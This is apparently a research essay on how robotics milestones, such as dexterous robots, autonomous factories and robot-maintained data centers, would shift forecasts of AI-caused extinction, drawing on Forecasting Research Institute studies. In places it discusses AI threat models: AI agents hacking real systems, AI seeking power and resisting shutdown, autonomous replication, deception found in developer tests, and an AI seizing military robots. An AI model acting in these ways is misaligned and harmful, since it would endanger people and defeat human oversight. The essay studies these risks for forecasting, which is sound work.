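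Robots that mainly have to move around have progressed further than those that handle objects. A ten-centimeter error that would make a gripper miss a glass usually doesn't stop a vehicle from reaching its destination. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, though only in certain areas and sometimes with people monitoring them. Wheeled robots and drones deliver food in parts of a few cities. Companies use thousands of self-driving trucks in remote mines, and underwater robots inspect pipes and cables for commercial customers.

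Battery life also limits what robots can do. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, while wheeled robots run for 10 to 20 hours but need fairly smooth ground. A fleet of robots maintaining a power network would need many spare batteries or places to charge along the way.

### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argues that today's humanoids won't become dexterous because they lack the necessary touch data. Someone turning a stiff key can feel whether it is fully in and how hard they can safely twist. A video shows where the hand went but not how hard it pressed. If Brooks is right, more hours of video will keep teaching robots where to put their hands but very little about what to do once they touch something.

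The failures of language models fit this account fairly well, since so many happen when the gripper grasps or aligns an object, but they don't prove it. Berman and colleagues gave their models readings from the gripper's force sensors, and the models still rarely finished a task. They may have been unable to use the readings because their training hadn't connected those numbers to touch, as Brooks would expect, or they may have misjudged distances. The large improvement from the cursor suggests that misjudging distances was an important part of the problem.

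Robots have also done several things that seem to require touch. The person who devised the Robot Olympics called using a key "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing", but Physical Intelligence's robot did it. A ByteDance robot threads laces through eyelets with an 83% success rate. The battery manufacturer CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. If that is true, it is the best counterexample to Brooks's claim, because a flexible cable bends differently every time.

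Cameras can probably replace touch when the robot can see what it is doing. For example, Skild AI's robot saw that an earphone was sitting badly in its case and corrected it. Relying on cameras is much harder inside a crowded computer case, where the robot's own hand may block the view. No robot in Rivière and Denain's review had attempted to connect all the cables in a computer. Robots also took several times longer than people on most of these delicate tasks, and they rarely did them with objects or in places they hadn't trained on.

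Brooks therefore seems to be right that poor touch sensing limits current robots, particularly when they can't see what they are handling. His argument gives less reason to expect the limit to last for decades, because companies can put touch sensors in grippers and start recording the data. The limit also doesn't apply to every machine that AI might use. A factory can redesign a connector to suit a simple gripper, just as warehouses already arrange their shelves to suit robots.

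### What the facts mean for the rival views

The premise that AI depends on people for its upkeep was still true at the end of 2026. Lee's 2023 list of jobs that robots couldn't do included fixing power lines, driving delivery trucks and replacing failing servers. Robots now inspect power lines, but fixing them requires the kind of handling that robots do worst. Robots also deliver food in small areas and plug in cables that are easy to reach. Self-driving trucks have taken over part of the work in some mines, but nobody has shown robots running a mine, power station or chip factory by themselves for months, or repairing one another without human mechanics.

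The evidence gives less support to the idea that physical skill must improve slowly. In the Stanford study, a better language model raised success from 38% to 100% with the same arm and no new robot data. Some tacit knowledge may still come only from experience, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but robots apparently benefit more from general AI than their argument implies. Their claim that deployment takes a long time seems better supported, at least for ordinary industrial robots, whose installations should grow by less than 10% a year until 2029.

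The same experiment gives some support to Cotra's suspicion that software is the main problem with today's robots, but it provides little evidence about Lee's worry that they will wear out. A day of folding napkins and three months of folding towels are among the longest runs with published results, and both are far shorter than the decades a human body can work. If robotics determines when AI could do without people, the most important unknowns are now probably how long robots last and how often human operators have to help.

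Robots' limitations barely affect the view that AI could cause a catastrophe through computers and human helpers. If anything, the experiments strengthen it slightly, because they show that a language model can use a robot someone else built if the robot has good controls. An AI that gained access to a laboratory's robot arm would no longer need a person for every step, though in 2026 it would still have gotten many steps wrong.

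Progress in robotics is now more closely tied to progress in general AI. When robots relied on small models and their own recordings, they could lag far behind chatbots, and the lag was little evidence about chatbots. General models can now control robots directly, so improvements in those models should soon improve robots too. Forecasters can increasingly use software tests to predict what robots will do, and it would be surprising if robots stopped improving while the software continued to advance.

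## How other milestones compare with robotics

Several other events would probably change forecasts of AI catastrophe more than a dexterous robot would. The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which searched for informative questions between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search's questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Very few of the search's questions were about robots, and the one robotics question that forecasters judged with some care ranked near the bottom for informativeness.

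### How the study found its questions

A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might come before an outcome, showing how much each event would change the outcome's probability. The outcome here was AI reducing the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to estimate the risk, then to name an event by about 2030 that would raise it a lot and was at least 10% likely. They repeated this for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, and promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions.

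Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so their suggestions mainly show what people who were already worried think is worth watching.

FRI turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, while five people who knew the concerned experts' views well picked the questions they thought those experts would value. Thirteen questions went forward, two of them from forecasting platforms. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, and 11 experts answered between three and six each. A later survey of seven of the superforecasters added eight more platform questions and two more from the interviews, bringing the total to 23.

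All eight superforecasters had also been skeptics in the model-car study, so the two studies mostly reflect the views of the same few people. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25%, while the experts' was 16.8%.

For questions about 2030, the superforecasters' average value of information (VOI) was about 1.2% of the ceiling for interview questions and 0.1% for platform questions. This difference was statistically significant (p = .025). If the two kinds of question were equally informative, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 40 times. For later dates, the average VOI of the interview questions was eleven times that of the platform questions, but the difference was not significant (p = .10).

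The comparison was slightly biased toward the interview questions. FRI chose most of them because they looked informative, but chose the platform questions because they were popular. People may forecast whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster because they care about chess, so a popular question isn't necessarily informative about AI risk.

### Which events ranked highest

The table gives some of the results. The multiplier is the average factor by which respondents' estimates of extinction risk would change if the event happened, and the share is the average VOI as a percentage of the ceiling.

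| Event and deadline | Superforecasters: chance, multiplier, share | Experts: chance, multiplier, share |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective (2050) | 6%, ×23, 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (2030) | 16%, ×13, 3.55% | 37%, ×1.9, 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 33%, ×2.5, 1.68% | 17%, ×1.2, 0.64% |
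| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power (2050) | 38%, ×2.4, 1.59% | 54%, ×1.4, 3.00% |
| Experts think cheap, extinction-level pathogens will be feasible (2030) | 39%, ×1.9, 1.37% | 25%, ×0.8, 0.18% |
| High spending on AI, but alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention (2070) | 38%, ×1.3, 0.54% | 19%, ×4.2, 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and convincingly aligned (2070) | 34%, ×0.8, 0.37% | 46%, ×1.5, 14.71% |
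| A machine matches graduate students in a two-hour exam (2040) | 53%, ×1.0, 0.14% | 60%, ×1.4, 4.19% |

One person can dominate these averages. A single superforecaster gave AI shutting people out of banking and voting a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's total extinction risk therefore came from scenarios where this happened. That answer reached 25% of the ceiling, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The multiplier of 13 also comes almost entirely from this person's hundredfold increase, since the others averaged about one. Without this answer, the interview questions' advantage over the platform questions would shrink by about a third but still be large.

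The model-car study ranked questions by their medians, which such outliers don't affect, so its percentages aren't comparable with these. The order within the table is also uncertain, because no question was significantly more informative than any other after McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

The superforecasters thought AI was slightly more likely than not to match graduate students on an exam by 2040, but on average this would not have changed their estimate of the risk of extinction. They reacted more to milestones involving deaths, exclusion from public life and AI seeking power. Experts expected to learn something from the exam result, but much more from whether anyone had built a capable AI that they could trust.

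The experts also expected the later questions to be far more informative. Their average share was 5.9% for questions about 2050 to 2070 and 0.63% for questions about 2030, a statistically significant difference. A milestone due by 2030 may come too early to be much evidence about the rest of the century, whether or not it involves a robot.

### Where robots ranked

The robotics question asked whether RoboCup, which runs football tournaments for robots, would announce before 2050 that it had met its ultimate goal of having fully autonomous humanoid robots beat human players. It ranked 21st of 23, with a share of 0.02%. Only two questions ranked lower, both at 0.00%: whether AI would make a full-length film and whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster. The question about AI making purchases for companies or consumers also had a share of 0.02%. The superforecasters seem to have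 had little interest in harmless feats of any kind, so the low share for football isn't good evidence that they considered physical skill unimportant.

One interviewee proposed a much more relevant robotics milestone, in which robots would do half of people's complex physical jobs by 2040. FRI's wording required at least one country with 20 million people to automate half of the physical labor that people did in 2023, in two or more industries from a list that included mining, construction, hospitals, car repair and cleaning. This would be far better evidence than AI being able to build a model car without people, although automating hotel cleaning and landscaping might satisfy it.

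This question did not reach the 20-minute survey, but it may still have been informative, because the one-minute judgments used in the selection were a poor guide to the longer ones. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' two sets of VOI scores was only 0.03. Every superforecaster who gave a quick answer on deep-learning revenue gave it a VOI of zero, and it then ranked third of 23 questions. The skeptics' zero for the model car also came from a quick exercise, which is another reason to doubt it.

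The top-ranked question also grew out of a scenario involving physical machines. An interviewee described powerful AI systems controlling many things in the physical world, with lethal consequences, and gave the loss of human control over military equipment as an example. FRI's writers kept the deaths and the poor response but dropped the requirement for physical control. A forecaster who considers military robots very dangerous could therefore express that view through the question about a million deaths.

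Some events may matter more in combination. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk under all 16 combinations of four top events happening or not: the million deaths, exclusion by AI, feasible pathogens and the disabling of an AI that sought power. Their combined estimate would rise to 10.7 times its original level if all four happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. None of the four is a robotics milestone, so this doesn't show whether a dexterous robot would matter more in combination with other events.

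### Which of the 2023 questions had been answered

By December 2026, none of the main questions in the model-car study had a clear "yes" answer, though two were open to dispute. The answers depend heavily on wording.

**Famous mathematics problems (disputed).** In 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, but the claim should count as unverified until independent mathematicians have confirmed the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication and waiting at least two years, so a question that depended on the prize would stay open much longer than one that depended on a correct proof. Judging by the 2023 answers, confirmation wouldn't make either group more worried.

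The milestone that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs has probably not been met. In May 2026, the best result METR had measured was an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Even if an expert wrote 100 finished lines an hour, which is fast, 10,000 lines would take 100 hours. The task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time would have to double about five times to reach that, and an 80% success rate still wouldn't be reliable. AI may well have written some working programs of this length, but showing that they contain no bugs is much harder.

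**Autonomous replication (probably unmet).** This milestone requires METR or a similar evaluator to find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A system that broke into another company's computers would have shown part of this, but it might still be unable to pay for its own computing power or survive a serious attempt to remove it. An alarming incident also might not count until an evaluator had tested the system properly.

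**Whether developers have disabled an AI that sought power is disputed.** *Conditional Trees* has a version of this question with a later deadline. It requires developers to have tried to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million after it did something on a list that includes hacking. The AI agents that got into real computer systems in the summer of 2026 arguably did something on that list. But the system must also have acted autonomously, and people can disagree about whether an agent is acting autonomously when it hacks to complete a task someone gave it. They can also disagree about whether stopping the agents counts as disabling the system if the developer keeps the underlying model.

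**The large-scale damage milestone has not been met.** The study asked about two escalating disasters caused by AI, and no known event by December 2026 comes close. A similar question in *Conditional Trees* required an event that killed at least 200 people or did $2 billion of damage, followed at least two years later by another. The hacking incidents of 2026 were serious warnings about what AI agents could do, but were not disasters on this scale.

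A milestone can be met without the event people had in mind, as a question about deception shows. The interviewee imagined a deployed AI doing something harmful that turned out not to be a mistake. Under FRI's wording, a leading developer's report that its own state-of-the-art system had behaved deceptively would also count. Developers have since published such reports, mostly from deliberate tests, so this condition was probably met well before 2026. The superforecasters had expected a "yes" to multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 3.2 on average, but a laboratory result may alarm them much less than the incident the interviewee described.

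The wording about exclusion from public life could produce a similar surprise. AI systems would satisfy it by keeping 1% of a country's people from much of their money for a year. According to the question's background notes, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. A bad fraud filter used by several big banks might satisfy the wording without any AI having sought power.

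### What people said would move them and what did

Risk estimates changed during the 2023 study before any of its questions had been answered. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9 in two months. Nearly all of the change came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. By comparison, learning the answer to the best question about 2030 was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one person from each group, by only about 1.2 points.

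Rosenberg and colleagues report that three of these participants cited the response of governments and the public as their reason. One of the three went from 21% to 18% because some regulation, which they had hardly considered before, now seemed likely. Another participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had come to expect an AI takeover that fell short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. AI capabilities were also advancing strikingly at the time, but the concerned participants had already expected this, and the reaction to it seems to have surprised them more.

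Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Two superforecasters raised their estimates of the probability of extinction between July 2023 and the survey of combined events in early 2024. One estimate quadrupled to 0.4%, and the other rose from 1% to 4.2%. Nobody else in that survey changed their estimate. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either the news of those months or thinking through 16 scenarios might explain the revisions. If thinking through the scenarios was the cause, the two forecasters changed their minds without learning any new fact about AI.

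The rise in the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94% overstates the change. The two revisions together add 3.5 percentage points, which would raise the average of seven people by 0.5 points. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from the method, because the researchers averaged the probabilities of the scenarios and the risks within them separately before combining the two.

The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey of researchers also doubled between the last two rounds, but different people may have replied each time, so this doesn't show that individuals changed their minds.

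None of this tests whether people predict their own reactions well, because almost none of the events they considered had happened. The main lesson is that a list of milestones can leave out what later matters most. FRI did ask about regulation, but the answers gave little indication of how much the political mood would change the views of some of the concerned participants.

McCaslin and colleagues propose asking participants for new estimates once the 2030 questions have answers, then comparing these with the estimates they had predicted. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to make the same kind of forecast, using four of the most informative questions. If enough people keep their forecasts up to date, the changes could show whether an event shifts estimates of extinction as much as forecasters had said it would.

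### Why accuracy about AI progress doesn't settle the risk

Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The experts' closer forecast on the Olympiad is weak evidence that they are also more likely to be right about extinction, because they gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to every extinction risk in the tournament, including nuclear war and disease. Someone who tends to expect dramatic change would have come closer on the Olympiad and also given a higher estimate of extinction, without knowing anything special about how AI might kill people. When FRI checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that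 the most and least worried participants had been about equally accurate overall.

The forecasting records that earned superforecasters their reputation don't establish how well they can forecast extinction from AI either. In one large comparison that McCaslin and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days. Extinction from AI is a technical subject, a distant prospect and an unprecedented event, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence about whether superforecasters' accuracy carries over to questions of any of these kinds.

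Expectations about capability also explain very little of the disagreement in the 2023 study, where the skeptics' and the concerned group's medians for powerful AI by 2100 were 90% and 88%. Suppose catastrophe requires such AI, and treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs. Then

skeptic: 0.12% / 0.90 = 0.13%

concerned: 20% / 0.88 = 23%

These would be their estimates if they became certain that powerful AI was coming. The skeptic's estimate would hardly change, and the gap between their estimates would grow slightly. They disagree about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and a correct prediction about mathematics or coding provides little evidence about that.

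Timing still matters to some extent. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, and experts put it at 6%. For extinction by 2200, their medians were 3% and 7%, so the experts' estimate fell from six times the superforecasters' to a little over twice. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how long a catastrophe would take after AGI arrives, and evidence that AI development was decades ahead of schedule could reasonably worry a superforecaster.

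FRI's expert panel still found AI progress hard to predict in 2026. Before the survey closed, AI had already reached the low end of the panel's year-end forecasts for software tasks. This should make people less confident in the panel's median date for AGI, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen after AGI.

### Evidence about alignment and society's response

Fifteen of the 21 experts interviewed for *Conditional Trees* named something about alignment as one of the best warning signs, and ten named a concrete harm. The question they found most informative was whether an AI that was both highly capable and convincingly aligned would exist by 2070. Their average answers suggest that they would raise their estimate of the probability of extinction from 17% to about 25% if no such AI existed, and lower it to about 10% if one did. Those figures come from only six experts, but the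 result doesn't depend on one extreme answer.

The superforecasters' average estimate would have fallen if no such system existed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took its absence as a sign that there might be no AGI at all. The same result could therefore move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions, because the question combines a capability with a safety achievement.

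Evidence about alignment can matter more than evidence about capability because many forecasters already expect powerful AI. If someone gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, proof that it will arrive would raise the risk estimate to about 22%. A new method of controlling AI that halved the danger from powerful systems would lower the estimate from 20% to 10%. For someone who doubts that powerful AI is possible, a surprising capability could still be the most important news.

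A disaster can even lower the estimate if people expect society to respond to it. A reader of a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute asked why experts would become more worried after AI had shut many people out of banking or voting, since such a shock might finally make governments act. The institute replied that the sample was tiny and that this kind of harm might not provoke a useful reaction. In its 2023 study, the concerned group expected to become less worried after two escalating disasters, mostly because society might respond. The million-deaths question ruled out an effective response by requiring a panel of experts to find that the world's actions had barely reduced the danger of a repeat.

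A forecaster's estimate of the risk after an AI disaster should therefore depend on what governments and developers did in the following months. The risk could be lower than before if they found the cause, fixed it and agreed to test other systems for it. It would be higher if they blamed bad luck and carried on, because they would have failed both to prevent the disaster and to learn from it.

Such evidence is hard to measure. Anyone can check whether a robot has built a car, but the question about aligned AI requires most leading safety researchers to be at least 75% confident that a system is "truly rather than deceptively aligned". They could be wrong, especially about a system clever enough to fool their tests. Political attention is no easier to judge. FRI proposed checking whether members of the US Congress mentioned AI safety about as often as they had mentioned Covid and pandemics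 in 2021, but politicians can talk about a danger constantly without doing anything to reduce it.

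## Which robotics milestones would be informative

For a robotics question to be useful in forecasting AI catastrophe, nobody should be confident of the answer beforehand, and a yes should lead to a clearly different estimate of the risk than a no. At least one of the views about robots should explain why the estimates differ, and the wording should rule out trivial successes. Being easy to check is not enough, because a forecaster may still learn almost nothing about the risk from the answer.

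### The model car as a test case

The answer to the model-car question was uncertain enough that many people could learn from it, with forecasts ranging from the median skeptic's 5% to Flint's 75%. Rosenberg and colleagues also recalculated the concerned group's VOI using the skeptics' lower probabilities for the milestone, while leaving the group's views on how alarming the robot would be unchanged. The median fell from 0.00089 to 0.00052.

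It does less well on the other tests. The concerned group's median estimate differed by only five points between a yes and a no, and the skeptics' median VOI was effectively zero. A robot that can follow written instructions through a long job is a reasonable sign of general AI progress. But it is poor evidence about whether AI still needs people, because being able to build a toy doesn't show that a robot could keep a power station running. It is no evidence about whether machines could kill everyone.

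The question's biggest fault is that one successful demonstration is enough for a yes. Given ten attempts, a robot that finishes the car 13% of the time would probably succeed at least once, as would one that finishes it 82% of the time. If the question required nine successes in ten attempts, the worse robot would almost never pass and the better one would pass about 44% of the time. It would also help if someone outside the company chose the kits after training ended, so that the robot couldn't practice on the one car the question names.

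Loose wording also lets people answer different questions without noticing. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine the milestone being met in an alarming way, while someone who doesn't may imagine it being met only technically. For the model car, one forecaster might picture a robot that can build anything, and another might picture a laboratory that spent a year getting a robot to build one kit. They could then disagree about what meeting the milestone would mean for the risk even if they agreed about what robots will be able to do.

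Sometimes a single clause provides most of a question's value. The FRI study asked whether, by 2030, someone would make a language model that never described violence but still performed well. A yes would have cut the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe to 8%. The question also required robust theoretical reasoning, and several participants said they cared about that clause because meeting it would mean that researchers understood language models much better. In a robotics question, the clause that matters might be "in homes that were not in the training data" or "with no human repairs".

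*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* adds the rule that a question must not overlap with the outcome it is supposed to predict. Asking whether robots will have killed nearly everyone by 2090 would score very high on informativeness, but the answer would come too late to be a warning.

### What an informative milestone is worth

Suppose Omar, a skeptic, puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 1%. He thinks there is a 20% chance that robots will run a factory for six months without human help by 2030. If they do, his estimate will rise to 3.37%, and if they don't, it will fall to 0.41%. These probabilities come from a benchmark that Rosenberg and colleagues use to show what a very informative question looks like, though they don't attach the probabilities to any particular event.

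The divergence is about 0.0076 for the rise and 0.0010 for the fall, so Omar's VOI is

0.20 × 0.0076 + 0.80 × 0.0010 = 0.0023

The most that someone with a 1% estimate could learn is 0.0243, and the question captures about 9.5% of that for Omar. The table shows how that share changes with his beliefs about the milestone, with his present estimate held at 1%.

| Chance of the milestone | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Share of the ceiling |
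|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 9.5% |
| 98% | 1.01% | 0.41% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 3.37% | 0.98% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1.20% | 0.95% | 0.09% |

If Omar is 98% sure that robots will reach the milestone, a failure would still more than halve his estimate, but he thinks a failure is very unlikely. If he gives the milestone a 1% chance, reaching it would be a strong warning sign, but he will probably never see it happen. In the last row, he is as uncertain about the robots as in the first, but neither outcome would change his estimate much.

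A share of 9.5% is high but not unprecedented. Rosenberg and colleagues found a median share of 9.53% when they took each skeptic's own best question. No single question did nearly as well for the group, and the highest group median for a question about 2030 was 1.15%. A milestone that is very informative for one skeptic may therefore be useless to another.

Omar's numbers also imply that he expects the milestone by 2030 in 67% of the futures that end in catastrophe, because he gives catastrophe a 1% chance and the milestone and catastrophe together a 0.20 × 3.37% = 0.67% chance. He expects it in only 19.5% of the other futures. This makes sense if he thinks any catastrophe would come early. But a catastrophe in 2090 could easily follow a robot factory that first ran by itself in 2045, and if Omar considers that sort of future likely, 3.37% is probably too high. A later deadline would make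 a large update easier to justify, though he would have to wait longer to learn whether the milestone was met.

### Robotics questions that are already open

Some public questions are mainly about price. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks* asks whether such a robot, able to learn from video, will cost less than $20,000. The forecast rose from about 42% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Unitree already sells a humanoid for $13,500, so the answer depends largely on what counts as general-purpose and as learning from video. Metaculus lists uncertainty about the criteria as a reason to expect a yes. Robots could also get cheaper without becoming more capable. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects the cost of parts and materials for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 by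 2030.

Sales are harder to stage than demonstrations. In October 2025, the forecast for Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), which covers humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031, was 3.47 million. Bank of America expects shipments of humanoids of all kinds to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, or about 2.4 million over the five years if they grow at a steady rate. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because the Metaculus figure is higher even though it covers only domestic robots. Only 23 people had answered the Metaculus question, so Bank of America's figure seems the safer guide. Sales also don't show how much housework robots do on their own, since some may go unused and others may be controlled by remote operators.

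Questions about particular companies or countries are often even less informative. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that Tesla's humanoids would be available to American consumers in May 2029. That date depends on both Tesla's business plans and its engineering. Forecasters also gave a 95% chance that China would be able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2025, so they could learn very little from a yes.

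Questions about housework are better because their answers aren't obvious and a robot that could do most chores in most homes would be a good sign of general progress. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable and general household robot in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. The Manifold prediction market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st* put the chance of such a robot before 2030 at 49%.

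The Manifold question still has a fault like the model car's. In comments on the market, one trader called it very generous, because only one robot has to exist and its developers could use an enormous amount of computing power for the demonstration. Another commenter replied that the robot would also have to meet a long list of requirements that no company was designing for. A trader who bet against the robot thought the real problems were repairs, airborne grease and different climates, not software. This trader said nobody had yet built a home device with even two or three powered joints in a row that was as reliable as an ordinary appliance. A question about whether households were still using their robots after a year would test this directly.

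Two other Metaculus forecasts from November 2025 show how much the standard matters. Forecasters expected machines to match kindergartners at building with Lego in March 2027. But Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale to the general public* (2024), which asks about a robot that can reliably and safely change a baby's diaper unassisted, had a median of July 2041, based on only 18 people. This wording would be very hard to satisfy with a stunt, because the robot has to be on sale and handle a soft, wriggling body without hurting it. The sale of such a robot would therefore be impressive, but its absence would be weaker evidence, since companies might avoid selling a capable robot for fear of lawsuits.

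Graded tests don't depend on a single task. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for humanoids, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a shirt. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that he expected them to take years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. That speed is informative to anyone who shared Holson's expectations, but less so than the score suggests, because the robot succeeded only about half the time on average. A better test would record the success rate on each task in several unfamiliar homes.

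The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has covered robotics. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes one of its questions, about when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips. No company could stage that many trips. The date would be good evidence about how quickly robots spread once they work, but poor evidence about whether robots can repair anything.

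The panel has also asked about scenarios that bundle many developments. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the panel's baseline scenario included disputed progress on household robots. It cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, who thinks the technology for a general-purpose household humanoid will take about another decade. If a scenario treats disputed progress as the baseline, forecasters never say how likely they think that progress is, and nobody can work out what they should learn if it doesn't happen.

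### Five candidate milestones

The table compares five milestones that would test the views more directly than the model car. If one of them does not happen by a reasonable deadline, people who would have raised their estimates had it happened should lower them, usually by a smaller amount.

| Milestone | Whose estimate should change | Direction if it happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots do most chores in unfamiliar homes | People who treat robots as a sign of general AI progress | Up, mainly for the next 15 years | Skills have transferred to new objects and places |
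| Robots run a factory for months without intervention | People who think catastrophe requires capable robots, or that robots decide when AI could do without people | Up | Machines last longer and need less help than skeptics expected |
| Robots maintain a data center without human hands | The same people | Up, possibly by a lot | AI has less reason to keep people alive |
| Robots make most parts of new robots | People who think robots decide when AI could do without people | Up, more for domination than for extinction | The fleet can grow quickly even if a few jobs still need people |
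| Armies field large robotic forces | People who think killing everyone requires physical reach | Up | An AI that took control of the forces would not have to build its own |

Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe without robots should change their estimate of the risk very little after the first four milestones. The military forces might matter more to them, because an AI good at hacking would have more weapons to seize.

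A housework milestone must test the robot in homes that are new to it, since Epoch AI warns that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed". It doesn't need a strict time limit, because slowness matters less than unreliability.

A question about whether a factory can run without human intervention has to count remote operators and visiting mechanics as intervention. It should also require the factory to make varied products, because a conventional machine that repeats one movement might run alone for a long time without any AI. If the factory kept running through breakdowns, that would help answer Lee's worry that robots wear out too fast.

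An operator could meet the data center milestone without robots by installing extra servers, locking the doors and leaving the broken ones in place. The milestone should therefore require robots to replace failed servers and cooling pumps for at least a year while the center runs at nearly full capacity. AI would still depend on people to make the spare parts, so the milestone would matter most if there were also a large stock of spares.

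Robots could make most of the parts in new robots, by number, while making only screws and brackets. A milestone for robots building robots should name the difficult parts, including motors, chips and the high-precision gears that Denain and Rivière identify as the scarcest. A count of parts also leaves out mining and power supply.

Military forces are the hardest to count. FRI said that AI drones in the war in Ukraine wouldn't qualify for its question about escalating disasters, because similar violence could plausibly have happened without the technology. A count of drones has the same problem, since people steer many of them. The number that can choose targets and keep fighting after losing contact with their operators would be more informative, but armies have good reasons to keep it secret, so the forecast might depend more on leaks than on changes in the robots themselves.

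Some of these milestones may seem so unlikely by 2030 that a question about them would be worth almost nothing in expectation, as when Omar gives his milestone a 1% chance. An easier threshold can help. For example, someone could ask whether robots will do half of the server replacements at one large site, rather than whether they will maintain a whole data center. The best threshold will differ between forecasters, because some will be nearly certain about outcomes that others consider open.

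### Milestones that arrive together

Suppose Omar also follows the housework milestone, and reaching it would by itself raise his estimate from 1% to 3.37%, as reaching the factory milestone would. Each success multiplies his odds of catastrophe by about 3.45. If both happened and he multiplied twice, his estimate would reach 10.7%.

That would be a mistake if one improvement in AI explains both successes. After the factory has succeeded, Omar might think the household robot has a 90% chance of success if a catastrophe is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so a second success should raise his estimate from 3.37% to about 3.8%. A failure would have a ratio of one half and should lower his estimate to about 1.7%. Omar would therefore learn more from the household robot's failure, which might mean that the factory's success depended on its orderly surroundings.

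The FRI study included two slightly different wordings of a question about AI replicating and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer to one would remove 5.35% of the median pair's disagreement, and learning the answer to the other would remove 5.69%. Learning both clearly wouldn't remove 11%, because the questions overlap.

Whether two milestones are redundant also depends on the observer's beliefs. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes Arjun, who sees two questions as nearly the same because he explains both with a single idea, such as the competence of institutions, and Bernice, who considers them separately. Cotra and Lee might differ in this way about robots. If software is the main obstacle, as Cotra suspects, then success in factories makes success in homes much more likely, so the second milestone adds little information. Lee has more reason to treat the milestones separately,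 because homes and factories wear machines out in different ways.

A forecaster who follows several milestones should estimate the risk if all of them happen, if none do, and if only some do, instead of adding a separate update for each one. It also helps to choose milestones that could fail for different reasons. Housework tests whether skills transfer to new places, months of factory work test durability, and making gears and chips tests whether robots can take over specialized manufacturing. If one company's new model folded shirts, loaded dishwashers and made beds in the same month, that should count as little more than one success. It would be more useful to know whether the robots were still working a year later.
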